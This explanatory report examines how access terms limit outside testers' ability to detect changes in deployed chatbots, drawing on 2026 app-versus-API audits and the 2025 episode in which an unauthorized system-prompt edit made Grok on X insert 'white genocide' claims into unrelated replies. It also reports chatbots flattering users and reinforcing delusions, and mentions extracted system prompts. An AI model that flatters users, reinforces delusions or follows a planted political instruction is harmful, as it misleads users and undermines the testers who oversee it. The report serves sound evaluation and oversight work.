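# How terms of access limit what outside testers can detect in deployed AI systems

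## What outside testers can reach and what they look for

The companies that build large AI models test them before release. University researchers, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and specialist non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research also test these systems, and are known as third-party evaluators or outside testers. Some use the same chatbot website as the public. Others write software that sends prompts to the model and receives replies through the developer's programming interface, or API. A few sign contracts that give them access the public doesn't have.

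Testers who work with developers mostly want to know whether a model can do something dangerous, such as writing working exploit code, and whether it tends to deceive its users. Some attack the safeguards to see if they hold. Academic audits of consumer chatbots often look for more ordinary problems, like social bias, flattery and made-up facts.

Developers have their own reasons for allowing outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, bring in independent methods and add expertise. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) adds protection against blind spots. These reasons assume that the tested system is the one people use and that it will not change soon afterwards. Either assumption may be wrong. A chatbot's behaviour can change overnight without a new model or an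 announcement, and whether an outsider notices depends heavily on the terms of access.

### One prompt, by app and by API

When someone types a question about mixing two painkillers into a chatbot's website, the text passes through many other components on its way to the model and back. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides this system into nine layers, including the model itself.

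The user types into a text box, and the web page may tidy up the text before sending it. The company's servers then look up the account's subscription tier, any A/B test it is part of (an experiment on a share of users), and any features that only some people have. These details can determine which variant of the model answers. Next, the software gathers the user's custom instructions, memory and conversation so far. It also adds the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator that the user normally never sees. The provider chooses how long the model reasons before answering and sets the sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each word is. A serving stack of schedulers and caches passes all of this to the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The model may call a tool such as web search. Finally, the software formats the reply, adds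 citations and may run it through a filter before anything appears on screen.

When the same question goes through the API, a program puts the text into a structured request and sends it to an endpoint, a named address that is supposed to serve one particular model. The request includes no memory or custom instructions unless the program adds them. By default there is also no app-style system prompt or search tool. The program can choose its own sampling settings, and the reply arrives as raw text. The app and API routes share a serving stack, possibly under different policies, and a set of weights.

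An app and its API may even use different weights. Wang and colleagues matched each app to the nearest documented API name, but they could not confirm that both served the same checkpoint (saved version of the model). They call this a central limitation of their work.

A new line in the app's system prompt or a stricter filter on the website therefore doesn't change the API. A host may compress the model behind one endpoint to save money without changing the app. Retraining could show up on both routes or on only one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "configuration drift" for cases where the checkpoint stays the same but the system around it changes, as when someone relaxes a filter's threshold, swaps in a different safety classifier, or changes the routing rules for some users or at some times of day. An audit that was right about the old configuration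 may then be wrong about the new one.

An outsider who notices a shift still has trouble identifying its cause. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers who cannot intervene at a single layer cannot tell whether the cause was a new checkpoint, rewritten instructions, or an interaction between components.

### From the app to the staff

The shallowest access is the consumer app. Its great advantage is that it includes every live layer, but the tester controls almost none of them. Testing through the app is also slow, and a company's terms of service may restrict the browser automation that would speed it up. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testing only the commercial product, by any route, limits what a tester can learn, because guardrails can hide what the model is capable of and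 rate limits may keep the tester from collecting enough replies for a statistically sound result.

A public API lets testers run prompts quickly and change the model's settings. Some APIs also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce a given word or piece of a word. If the behaviour being tested shows up in a single word of output, one log probability can replace many samples, provided the API lists that word.

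At the next level of access, a developer gives testers an API with reduced safeguards. It may switch off the classifiers that block certain inputs and outputs, or supply a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer every request. This is meant to prevent refusals, because a tester can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have complied. The developer may also show the chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before its answer. According to Charnock and colleagues, this helps testers distinguish a refusal, or an apparent underperformance, from a real limit on ability.

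White-box access lets testers inspect the model's weights and activations (the internal values it computes while processing a prompt), and usually lets them retrain the model. The broadest access extends to the company's documents, logs and staff, from which testers can learn things they couldn't learn by prompting the model.

Researchers have not agreed on labels for these steps. Charnock and colleagues treat helpful-only models as a form of black-box access, where the tester sends inputs and reads outputs. Brundage and colleagues classify them as "outside-the-box", together with source code and documentation. Chain of thought can accompany black-box access in one scheme but counts as grey-box in the other. The
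 statement that testers had "black-box access" is therefore less exact than it sounds. Charnock and colleagues complicate the labels further by combining access, information and time into three levels of their own.

Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. Log probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture, and someone who learns where a safety classifier fails could leak or exploit that information. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with technical controls and non-disclosure agreements, as other industries do. But Brundage and colleagues reported that, as of January 2026, most evaluators had the same access as the public, and testing with model internals was rare.

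Deeper access doesn't always make a change easier to catch. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, says that the access needed varies with the question. Inputs and outputs may be enough to check whether an application produces discriminatory outcomes, but finding out what a thief could do with a stolen model requires far more. Yet even a tester with a full copy of the weights on a private server won't see the company's changes to the live product's system prompt. Brundage and colleagues similarly note that "special treatment" for the tester would undermine tests of controls such as abuse monitoring. To learn whether the company catches misuse, the tester has to look like an ordinary customer.

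### What a testing agreement fixes

Everybody who tests a closed system does so under some agreement, if only the terms of service that they clicked through. Testers with special access sign contracts, which Brundage and colleagues describe as almost always bilateral, ad hoc and confidential. Whatever the form, the same terms decide what the tester can find:

- The route: the app, the public API, or a private endpoint that no customer uses.
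- The model version. A name can be pinned or floating. In spring 2026 OpenAI's API offered both "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", with a date in it, and "gpt-5.3-chat-latest", which by its own wording may lead to something else next month.
- The time allowed. Charnock and colleagues found a range from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.
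- The number of queries, per minute or in total.
- Whether safeguards are on or off. A test with them on measures the product, and a test with them off comes closer to measuring the model.
- Whether the tester sees the chain of thought, and if so, whether in full, in summary or as a few chosen examples.
- Confidentiality. It can bind both sides, since a developer that trains on the tester's questions spoils them for next time. Companies often decline to promise that they won't, according to Brundage and colleagues.
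- Publication: who may report the results, when, and whether the developer can ask for cuts.
- Scope, meaning the systems, methods and kinds of finding that the agreement covers.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists five things that assessments should disclose: the system tested, its tools and test software, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. With this information, readers could judge a published test much better than most system cards (the reports that developers issue with new models) now allow. The list does not cover whether testers are free to discuss the test, and the public cannot judge a test when a contract keeps a bad result private.

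### Unauthorised and undisclosed changes

An unauthorised change is one made without the approval that the developer's own procedures require, such as when an employee edits the live system prompt and skips the review. An undisclosed change is one that the developer properly approved but did not announce to users or testers, such as when management decides to serve a cheaper model at busy hours and tells nobody outside the company.

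Unauthorised and undisclosed changes call for different remedies. An unauthorised change points to weak internal controls, and the company may not have known about it. With an undisclosed change, the controls worked but the company chose not to tell the public. The two can look identical to an outside tester, who can see that the system's replies have changed but can't tell from them who approved the change.

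A test can show that behaviour changed, but it seldom shows who approved the change. Unless the company volunteers that information, the tester needs change records. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several relevant types of access, including system logs, approval emails, request tickets, escalation threads, decision logs and interviews with the staff who run a given process. By checking an edit's timestamp against the approval tickets, an auditor could quickly establish who approved the change or that no approval was recorded.

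That assumes the records are complete and honest. At the lowest of the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect gaps between its documents and its practice. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to find such gaps from the next level up, where the work takes months and includes interviews across several departments. They loosely estimate the price at $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level and $1 million or more for the next. Hardly anyone outside a formal engagement will see internal records such as approval tickets.

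### How many queries it takes

To detect a change, a tester has to use an access route where the change is present and send enough queries for it to show. The number of queries needed can be calculated.

Let p be the probability that a single reply shows the behaviour. The chance that a reply does not show it is 1 − p. If the queries are independent, the chance that n replies all fail to show it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

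1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behaviour appears in 1 of 1,000 replies, a tester needs 2,995 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because that is the smallest n for which 0.999^n is at most 0.05. In their audit of chat apps, Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries per three hours. At that rate, 2,995 queries would take about 60 hours. A program sending ten queries a second to an API (an assumed rate) would finish in about five minutes.

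| Replies that show the behaviour | Queries for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Time at 150 per three hours | Time at ten per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 hours | 30 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 60 hours | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 25 days | 50 minutes |

A tester needs about 3/p queries to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in a fraction p of replies. The same rule applies when a test finds nothing. A tester who sends 3,000 queries without seeing the behaviour can say with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 replies, for that access route and kind of prompt, but can't conclude that it never happens.

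If the change is absent from the route, p is zero, and the formula gives zero for every n. A million API calls will not reveal an instruction that exists only in the app's system prompt. Testers can easily send many queries through the API, but this is much harder in the app, where users encounter the change.

The formula is valid only if the queries are independent, and they may not be. If the company has switched on a new behaviour for one account in 1,000, a tester who sends 2,995 queries from one account has only a 0.1% chance of seeing it, because every query depends on whether that account was selected. Spreading the queries over many accounts helps, if the terms allow it. The value of p also depends on the prompts. An altered instruction about one political topic may show in half of all replies on that topic and in none about cooking, and a tester who doesn't know what to look for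 will mostly ask about unrelated topics.

Many changes can't be detected from a single reply because they only make an ordinary behavior somewhat more or less frequent. To detect them, the tester needs to compare the current rate with a baseline from before the change. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, calculated in advance that it would need at least 197 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a small difference in accuracy, roughly the gap between 50% and 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. The required number grows with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a shift of one percentage point would take about a hundred times as many questions, or nearly 20,000.

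### What gets in the way

The arithmetic also assumes that the system stays the same while the tester works. Brundage and colleagues list changes and other obstacles that disrupt testing. Rate limits can be "crushingly low". Providers update a model in the middle of a test, which invalidates the results so far. When their servers are overloaded, some providers swap in a weaker model, or a quantized one (with its weights rounded to save computing), without telling anyone. New reasoning settings appear without warning and break assumptions that the test relied on. Some API bugs surface only after hours of running, and very large, slow models cause other faults, such as server timeouts. Testers often have only days to work, and limited ways to check whether the model has changed.

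These obstacles reduce n and p directly. Suppose an update halfway through the 2,995 queries introduces the one-in-1,000 behaviour. Only about 1,500 queries then reach the new version, and the chance of catching the behaviour falls from 95% to about 78%. Such an update is a real possibility during a 60-hour run through an app, but very unlikely during a five-minute run on an API. Switching to a weaker model under heavy load is a worse problem because p then depends on the time of day, and a tester who runs jobs overnight to avoid the rate limits may never reach the weaker model.

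Nobody has established how common these problems are. Brundage and colleagues give no counts and say they rely on direct experience where published sources are lacking. Several of them work for testing organisations, which stand to gain from better access. But the complaints are not new. For *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) interviewed researchers and reviewed six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that most developers were not clear enough about which model version or additional filters a researcher was dealing with, that developers enforcing their terms of service can suspend the accounts of people doing safety tests, and that few developers had adequate appeals. A safety test that sends a few thousand prompts on a dangerous subject from one account can look like the misuse an abuse team tries to stop.

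## The same prompts sent to the app and to the API: two audits from 2026

Researchers mostly test language models through the API, because a program can send thousands of prompts that way overnight. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to flatter its user or agree too readily. Researchers relied mainly on APIs in 96% of those studies, while most of the public uses the app. This difference matters mainly if the app and the API give different answers. To check, a group at Stanford and a group at Princeton each sent the same prompts to both, and published their results in 2026.

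### How the Stanford audit worked

Wang and colleagues at Stanford compared seven systems: GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, three sizes of Claude (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes. They collected replies between 6 March and 24 May 2026.

The team used nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Six cover general abilities such as school maths, science and common sense, and contain 28,659 questions in total. That was far too many to put through a website, so the team used a distilled version with the 858 most informative questions. They took another 200 questions from BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, and 200 from AA-Omniscience, which tests knowledge of expert facts.

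The ninth benchmark, AITA, is based on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each of its 100 pairs of posts tells the same story twice, once from the side of the person the forum cleared and once from the opposite side. A model loses the point if it tells both posters they did nothing wrong, because it is then agreeing with whoever asks.

The team sent every prompt to every system five times by each route, collecting about 102,000 replies. To keep the comparison fair, they used accounts with the same subscription and settings within each provider, turned off memory and chat history, and began each trial in a clean browser profile. They also switched off web search and other tools. Gemini had no such switch, so on both routes they told the model in the prompt not to search. One app turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so the software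 had to enter the text without pasting it. A program waited until every session was ready, then sent the question to the app and the API within seconds, so that a mid-study update would affect both. The team stripped the formatting from the app's replies and scored both sets the same way.

These controls rule out the text box, memory, tools and formatting as causes of any difference. The main remaining candidates among the layers described earlier are the hidden instructions, the routing, the serving stack and the weights.

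### Lower and less steady scores in the app

Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did worse in the app. The gap ran from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking, but single tests varied far more than that:

| System and test | API score (%) | App score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 on AITA | 72.6 | 44.2 |
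| GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles) | 94.0 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast on AITA | 85.8 | 66.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC (science exams) | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant on BBQ | 91.5 | 93.9 |

AITA accounts for much of the average gap. Its gap across the seven systems is 11.9 points, while the mean for the other eight benchmarks is about 2.4. So the apps were a little less accurate on most benchmarks and much more likely to side with the user.

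The app was also less consistent than the API. Wang and colleagues measured how often two runs of the same question by the same route got the same mark, and found 96.9% agreement for the API and 94.8% for the app. Two runs therefore disagreed about two-thirds more often in the app (5.2% of the time) than through the API (3.1%). GPT 5.4 Thinking was by far the worst case. Its agreement on WinoGrande fell from 95.9% through the API to 77.5% in the app.

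The seven systems ranked somewhat differently in the app than through the API. The correlation between the two orders averaged 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Claude Sonnet beat Claude Haiku by five points on WinoGrande through the API but lost by less than one point in the app. This difference in rankings is probably the weakest of the headline results. On the school maths test the correlation was only 0.07, but all seven API scores were between 97.9% and 99.1%, so almost any noise would change the order. On AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96.

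The paper also found that GPT 5.4 Thinking's scores differed by 5.0 points between its app and its API. That is slightly more than the difference between GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant through the API, which averaged 4.5 points per benchmark, with neither model consistently ahead. A tester who measured a baseline through the API in March and then checked the app in April could easily report that the company had swapped the model when nothing had changed.

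### Trying to rebuild the app through the API

The gap between the app and the API would be only a nuisance if testers could reproduce the app by adjusting the API's settings. The obvious setting to try is the system prompt. Purported system prompts for the big chatbots, extracted or leaked, are publicly available. Wang and colleagues found them for five of their seven systems, added them before the same API queries, and reran the nine benchmarks.

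The mean absolute gap between app and API, which counts a difference in either direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. That change is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and in 22 of the 45 pairings of system and benchmark a significant gap remained. (Averaging the 45 gaps printed in the paper's appendix gives smaller figures, about 3.8 points before and 4.2 after, so the published pair must come from some finer calculation. Neither pair shows the gap closing.)

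The circulated system prompts had large effects on API scores, but those effects often went in the wrong direction or too far, and they roughly cancelled out in the average. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a scene, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 88.3% through the plain API, 63.0% with the prompt added, and 91.3% in the app. On AITA, the prompt lowered Gemini 3 Flash Fast's score from 85.8% to 55.9%, well below the app's 66.8%. GPT 5.4 Thinking came much closer to its app score on AITA, falling from 84.8% to 73.4% with the prompt, compared with 75.6% in the app.

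The paper acknowledges that the leaked system prompts may be outdated or incomplete, so the experiment can't rule out the real system prompt as the main cause of the difference between the app and the API. It does show that outsiders can't rely on a leaked prompt to reproduce the app's behavior. Adding the prompts lowered agreement between repeated runs from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the app's level, which suggests that long system prompts account for some of the app's inconsistency.

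The other controls had even less effect. Changing the sampling settings made no detectable difference to accuracy across two benchmarks and four models. Changing how long the model reasoned made a significant difference in only one of eight tests, where accuracy varied by 2.2 points.

The team also checked whether its results depended on the account used or the time of day. Three ChatGPT accounts with the same plan and settings scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8% on BBQ, a spread that falls just short of statistical significance. The other providers' accounts agreed to within about a point. The hour of day explained at most 0.11% of the variation, which is weak evidence against the suspicion that these companies were quietly serving weaker models at busy times, at least to paying customers in spring 2026. The paper is inconsistent about whether each BBQ question got a fresh chat or followed earlier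 ones in the same session, but scores barely changed for the two systems the team re-ran with fresh chats.

### Long conversations with ChatGPT

The Stanford prompts were exam questions and short dilemmas. The Princeton study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), looked at what happens when someone with a shaky hold on reality talks to a chatbot at length. It uses 14 opening messages from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark. In one, a person who has slept two hours thinks the elevators are stopping on whatever floors the person has in mind. In another, someone suspects that redacted vaccine contracts hide something.

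A second language model, Kimi K2, then played the user for 20 turns, with instructions to be trusting and easily led. The team ran each of the 14 conversations with both ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the app and the API, for 56 in total. For the app, research assistants copied each message by hand into a paid ChatGPT account, using its temporary chat mode. The API requests went through OpenRouter, an intermediary that forwards requests to many companies' models.

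Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3. One reply can contain several instances, so the averages can go well above 3:

| Average strength per turn | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, app | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, app |
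|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referral to outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

ChatGPT-4o looked much worse through the API than in the app, while ChatGPT-5 looked somewhat better. Between the two models, harmful behaviour fell by a factor of 6.5 through the API but by a factor of 3.3 in the app, so a tester with only API access would have overstated OpenAI's improvement.

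That finding is better supported for ChatGPT-4o than for ChatGPT-5. If we treat the conversations as independent, the gap in ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviour is about 2.7 times its standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance. For ChatGPT-5, the gap in harmful behaviour is smaller than the standard error on either route, and the gap in helpful behaviour is about 1.8 times its standard error, slightly below the usual threshold for significance. With 14 conversations per cell, this is weak evidence that ChatGPT-5 looks better through the API than in the app. Klem and Peters also point out that the Princeton team reported no significance test for the difference in sycophancy.

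The length of the test also affected the results. At first, ChatGPT-4o showed more delusion reinforcement and escalation through the API than in the app, but the gap shrank as the conversation went on and was gone after about turn 15. ChatGPT-4o's referrals to help in the app peaked at turn 4 and then declined, so a test that stopped after five turns would have missed most of the decline. ChatGPT-5's referrals in the app increased towards the end.

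The two human graders agreed only moderately. The correlation between their turn-by-turn scores was 0.41 across the eight behaviours and 0.52 for the harmful and helpful totals. On harmful advice it was 0.09, so their scores were almost unrelated. The team also had GPT-5 grade every reply, and each human agreed with GPT-5 more than with the other human. Kirgis and colleagues report that the main results hold whichever grader they use. The most reliable individual finding is the one on referral to outside help, because the graders agreed best on it (0.68) and because ChatGPT-4o did it about 40 times as much in the app as through the API.

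### The same endpoint in August and October

SpiralBench's author had already run these openings through OpenAI's API in mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 came out. The Princeton team repeated them in early October through the same endpoint, "gpt-5-chat-latest". GPT-5 graded both rounds. In August the endpoint produced roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. In October it produced more helpful than harmful behaviour, by a broadly similar factor.

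Each round had only one conversation per opening, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. But the results for ChatGPT-4o's endpoint were about the same in both rounds, so the grader or the simulated user is unlikely to have caused the reversal. Something behind the GPT-5 endpoint had almost certainly changed.

According to OpenAI's documentation, the endpoint points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. A routine update could therefore explain the reversal, and nothing here suggests an unauthorised change. Even so, a careful audit from August would have badly misdescribed the system that had the same name in October.

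The other endpoint held steady over the same weeks, and a tester who reruns the same prompts, as Kirgis and colleagues did, can detect a shift that large with only 14 conversations. Their conclusion that safety benchmarking is almost pointless when the deployed model can change the next day is therefore too strong. Detecting smaller shifts takes proper statistics, which a later section covers.

### Do other studies agree?

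In *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues tested whether the app censors more than the API. In October 2025 they sent 100 sensitive statements about religion, politics, sex, hate and crime to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 by both routes. They concluded that the web versions consistently moderate more.

The evidence that the apps are more restrictive than the APIs is thin. Two authors judged the replies together and found the Gemini app more restrictive on 6 statements and the API more restrictive on 4. For ChatGPT, the counts were 3 and 1. Differences this small could be due to chance. An AI judge, Claude Haiku, found the ChatGPT app more restrictive on 78 statements and the API on 5, but its verdicts on ChatGPT matched the human verdicts only 14% of the time. A separate classifier labelled 82% of app replies and 58% of API replies as moderated, but only ChatGPT showed that pattern,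 with 86% in the app and 26% through the API. For Gemini, the rate was lower in the app (78%) than through the API (89%).

The design also has a flaw, because the same extra sentence of instruction was sent as a system prompt through the API but as part of the user's message in the app, and models may treat the two differently. The most reliable result is that the app and the API differed in reply length, which can be measured without a judge and holds however the moderation results are interpreted. ChatGPT's replies were about twice as long in the app as through the API, while Gemini's were a third longer through the API.

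Klem and Peters, at Utrecht, had far more data, with 57,000 replies from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They measured four kinds of social sycophancy, such as softening a criticism the user has earned. Pooled over the four kinds, the app was more sycophantic than the API for three of the companies. ChatGPT's rate, for example, was 81.6% in the app and 63.6% through the API. DeepSeek was more sycophantic through the API. In one test, it told both sides of a quarrel that they were in the right for 82.3% of pairs through the API and 43.0% in the app. The researchers put each question to the apps three times, and all three rounds led to the same conclusion for 15 of the 16 comparisons, so the differences aren't just random variation between replies.

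The Utrecht and Stanford audits disagree about whether ChatGPT 5.3 is more sycophantic in the app or through the API. Both used the same two-sided test, but Klem and Peters found the app more sycophantic by 24 points, while Wang and colleagues found it less sycophantic by 3 points. The Stanford team used ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, the Utrecht prompts demanded a verdict with no explanation, and the test dates may differ. Any of these might explain the disagreement, but the available evidence doesn't show which.

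*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), which scored how far chatbots endorse pseudo-scientific claims (higher means more endorsement), also found gaps in both directions between the API and the web version. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 and 35.7. Grok 4.1 Fast scored nearly the same on both in November 2025, with 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In a later round, the API score held steady at 75 but the web version mostly scored zero, a change that a tester using only the API would have missed.

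### What follows for catching a change

The Stanford and Princeton audits each compared the app with the API at about the same time. Neither team deliberately introduced a change to see whether testers could find it, so the results don't provide a detection rate. The benchmarks would also not be well suited to such a test, since a new instruction about one politician would probably not change scores on pronoun puzzles.

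Still, the audits suggest that testers can't measure the gap between app and API once and then use it to convert later API results into estimates for the app. That would work only if the gap stayed constant. The Grok results suggest that it can open up within months, and the conflicting results from Stanford and Utrecht suggest that it may depend on the account or the wording of the prompt. To find out whether the app has changed, a tester needs an earlier reading from the same app, with the same kind of account and the same prompts.

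Even then, small changes will be hard to detect. The three supposedly identical ChatGPT accounts in the Stanford audit differed by up to 3.2 points on BBQ, so a real drop of that size, measured from a single account, would look much like the difference between accounts.

Like the Stanford team, Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton couldn't confirm that the app and the API served the same checkpoint. They assumed so based on OpenAI's documentation, but they list ways the replies could still differ, including extra training, compressed weights, safety filters, and a router that sends sensitive conversations to another model. If the gap between app and API widens, an outsider therefore can't tell whether the weights or the instructions are responsible.

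### Why app audits stay small

The obvious remedy is to test the app directly and often, but Wang and colleagues warn that platforms' terms of service may restrict browser automation, even for research, and that other researchers could face legal or practical trouble in repeating their work. In the guidance published with their software, they tell users to comply with the applicable terms, but those terms may well prohibit running the software.

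Companies have decent reasons for such terms. Automated accounts can overload a service, copy its output in bulk to train a rival, or generate spam, and a site can't easily distinguish a researcher's script from anyone else's. But the terms restrict automated access to the app, which most people use, while the API, which exists for programs, stays open.

Testers face technical barriers as well as legal ones. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to automate the web versions with Selenium, a standard tool for controlling browsers, but couldn't get their queries through. They got a message about denial-of-service protection and entered the prompts by hand instead. The Princeton team worked by hand from the start, and its paper thanks 17 undergraduates for coding the transcripts. Klem and Peters automated their collection, but they list bot detection and website changes among the things that can interrupt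 it.

Working by hand keeps samples small, and that limits what a tester can hope to see. By the rule from the previous section, n replies give a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once if it occurs in about 3 out of every n:

| Audit | How prompts reached the app | App replies per system | Rarest behaviour it would probably catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klem and Peters | Automated | 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
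| Wang and colleagues | Automated | about 7,290 | 1 in 2,400 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | By hand | 280 | 1 in 93 |
| Lipphardt and colleagues | By hand | 100 | 1 in 33 |

These are best cases. They assume that any prompt could trigger the behaviour and that the replies are independent, but the automated audits repeated their questions and the Princeton replies came in long conversations.

Automated testing is still slow. The Stanford team capped its rate at 150 queries per three hours, partly to avoid setting off bot detection. At that rate, one account needs 29 hours to go through the 1,458 prompts once, so it couldn't finish a daily check before the next one was due. Running all five trials on all seven systems would take one account about six weeks without a break. More accounts would speed this up, but they cost money, and the company can suspend them.

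Kirgis and colleagues want companies to offer endpoints that match the chat interface as closely as possible, so that testers can work at API speed without the difficulties of testing through the website. OpenAI already described its "chat-latest" endpoints in roughly those terms, but ChatGPT-4o behaved very differently on them than in the app. A better endpoint would have to include the router, the filters and the live system prompt. Testers would still need permission to collect enough replies from the app to check that the endpoint matches it.

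## Grok's changed instructions on X in 2025

The Stanford and Princeton audits did not include a known change to a live product. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, went through three such changes in 2025. People can use Grok through its own app and website, and developers can reach xAI's models through an API. Grok also runs as a bot on X, the social network that xAI owned by then. Anyone can get a public reply from the bot by writing "@grok" under a post.

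### South Africa under unrelated posts

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot on X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The phrase refers to a conspiracy theory that someone is trying to exterminate white people, in this case white farmers. One user asked how many times HBO had changed its name and got the right answer, followed by a paragraph about farm attacks.

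According to Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About ‘White Genocide’*, Aric Toler, a New York Times journalist, was the first to spot the pattern. Gizmodo then tried it. Under a comedy writer's photo of a puppy, its staff wrote "@grok is this true?" and got a reply about farm murders. Two other attempts, on a joke about candles and on a magazine article, got ordinary answers. In CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025), reporters reproduced the behaviour from several X accounts, so one user's settings can't have been the cause. (At least one of CNBC's prompts mentioned white genocide itself, which makes it a weaker test than the puppy.)

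xAI explained itself late on Thursday, in a statement printed in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok response bot on X. The new text directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said that this broke its internal policies and that whoever did it had circumvented the usual code review.

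xAI's statement did not name anyone. Newsday (2025) reported that an employee had made the change, but Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide* noted that xAI never plainly said so. Gizmodo suspected Musk, who often posts about "white genocide", but admitted that it had no proof.

xAI's statement also gave no end time. The Atlantic's *The Day Grok Told Everyone About ‘White Genocide’* (2025) has the replies stopping by Wednesday afternoon, which would mean the change lasted roughly twelve hours at most, if the magazine was using Eastern time. CNBC, on the other hand, dates the users' complaints to that same afternoon. By 6:45 p.m. Eastern, Gizmodo found that its reply about the puppy had disappeared, along with many others.

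xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to let the public comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees couldn't edit the prompt without review. It would also have a team watching around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

### Which layer had changed

Outsiders could see that the bot was behaving oddly, but their only evidence that the prompt was responsible was xAI's statement. Before that statement came out, The Atlantic had suggested that someone might have edited the system prompt, trained the model on more material about South Africa, or altered the model's internals directly. The bot also reads posts on X as it answers, and Musk had been posting about white farmers that week.

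Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got the same kind of reply to a photo from a dog show. She told Newsday that someone had clearly "hard-coded" the answer, because chatbot replies normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points. The repetition is consistent with an added instruction but doesn't show where it was added. The News Minute's *Grok’s ‘white genocide’ responses show how generative AI can be weaponized* reports that independent researchers later put a similar instruction before ordinary prompts and got similar replies. Their test shows that one added instruction would have been enough, but nobody outside xAI has seen the actual text.

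Several people asked Grok about its instructions. Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* describes a supposedly word-for-word system prompt that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci obtained from Grok. It included an order to apply the white genocide narrative "even if the query is unrelated". Tufekci warned that Grok might have made this up. Grok was also citing users' posts and news reports as evidence of tampering, so its account may only have repeated what people on X were already saying. By Thursday morning, its replies to CNBC denied that anyone had programmed it this way.

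Landymore also reports a different theory from Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta. Fraser thought that a separate model, hidden from users, searched X and the web and then passed Grok a "Post Analysis" along with the question. If xAI had changed that model's instructions, Grok's own system prompt would have shown no sign of it. Fraser was speculating, and xAI's statement suggests that the bot's own prompt was changed. But an outsider reading replies on X could not have told which set of instructions had been changed.

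### What each kind of tester would have seen

The tests that reporters and Golbeck described went through X. Any claim about how the API or the Grok app would have responded that day is therefore an inference, and it depends on xAI having told the truth about where the change was.

A tester with only API access would probably have got ordinary answers about baseball and HBO all day, because the X bot's instructions don't apply to the API.

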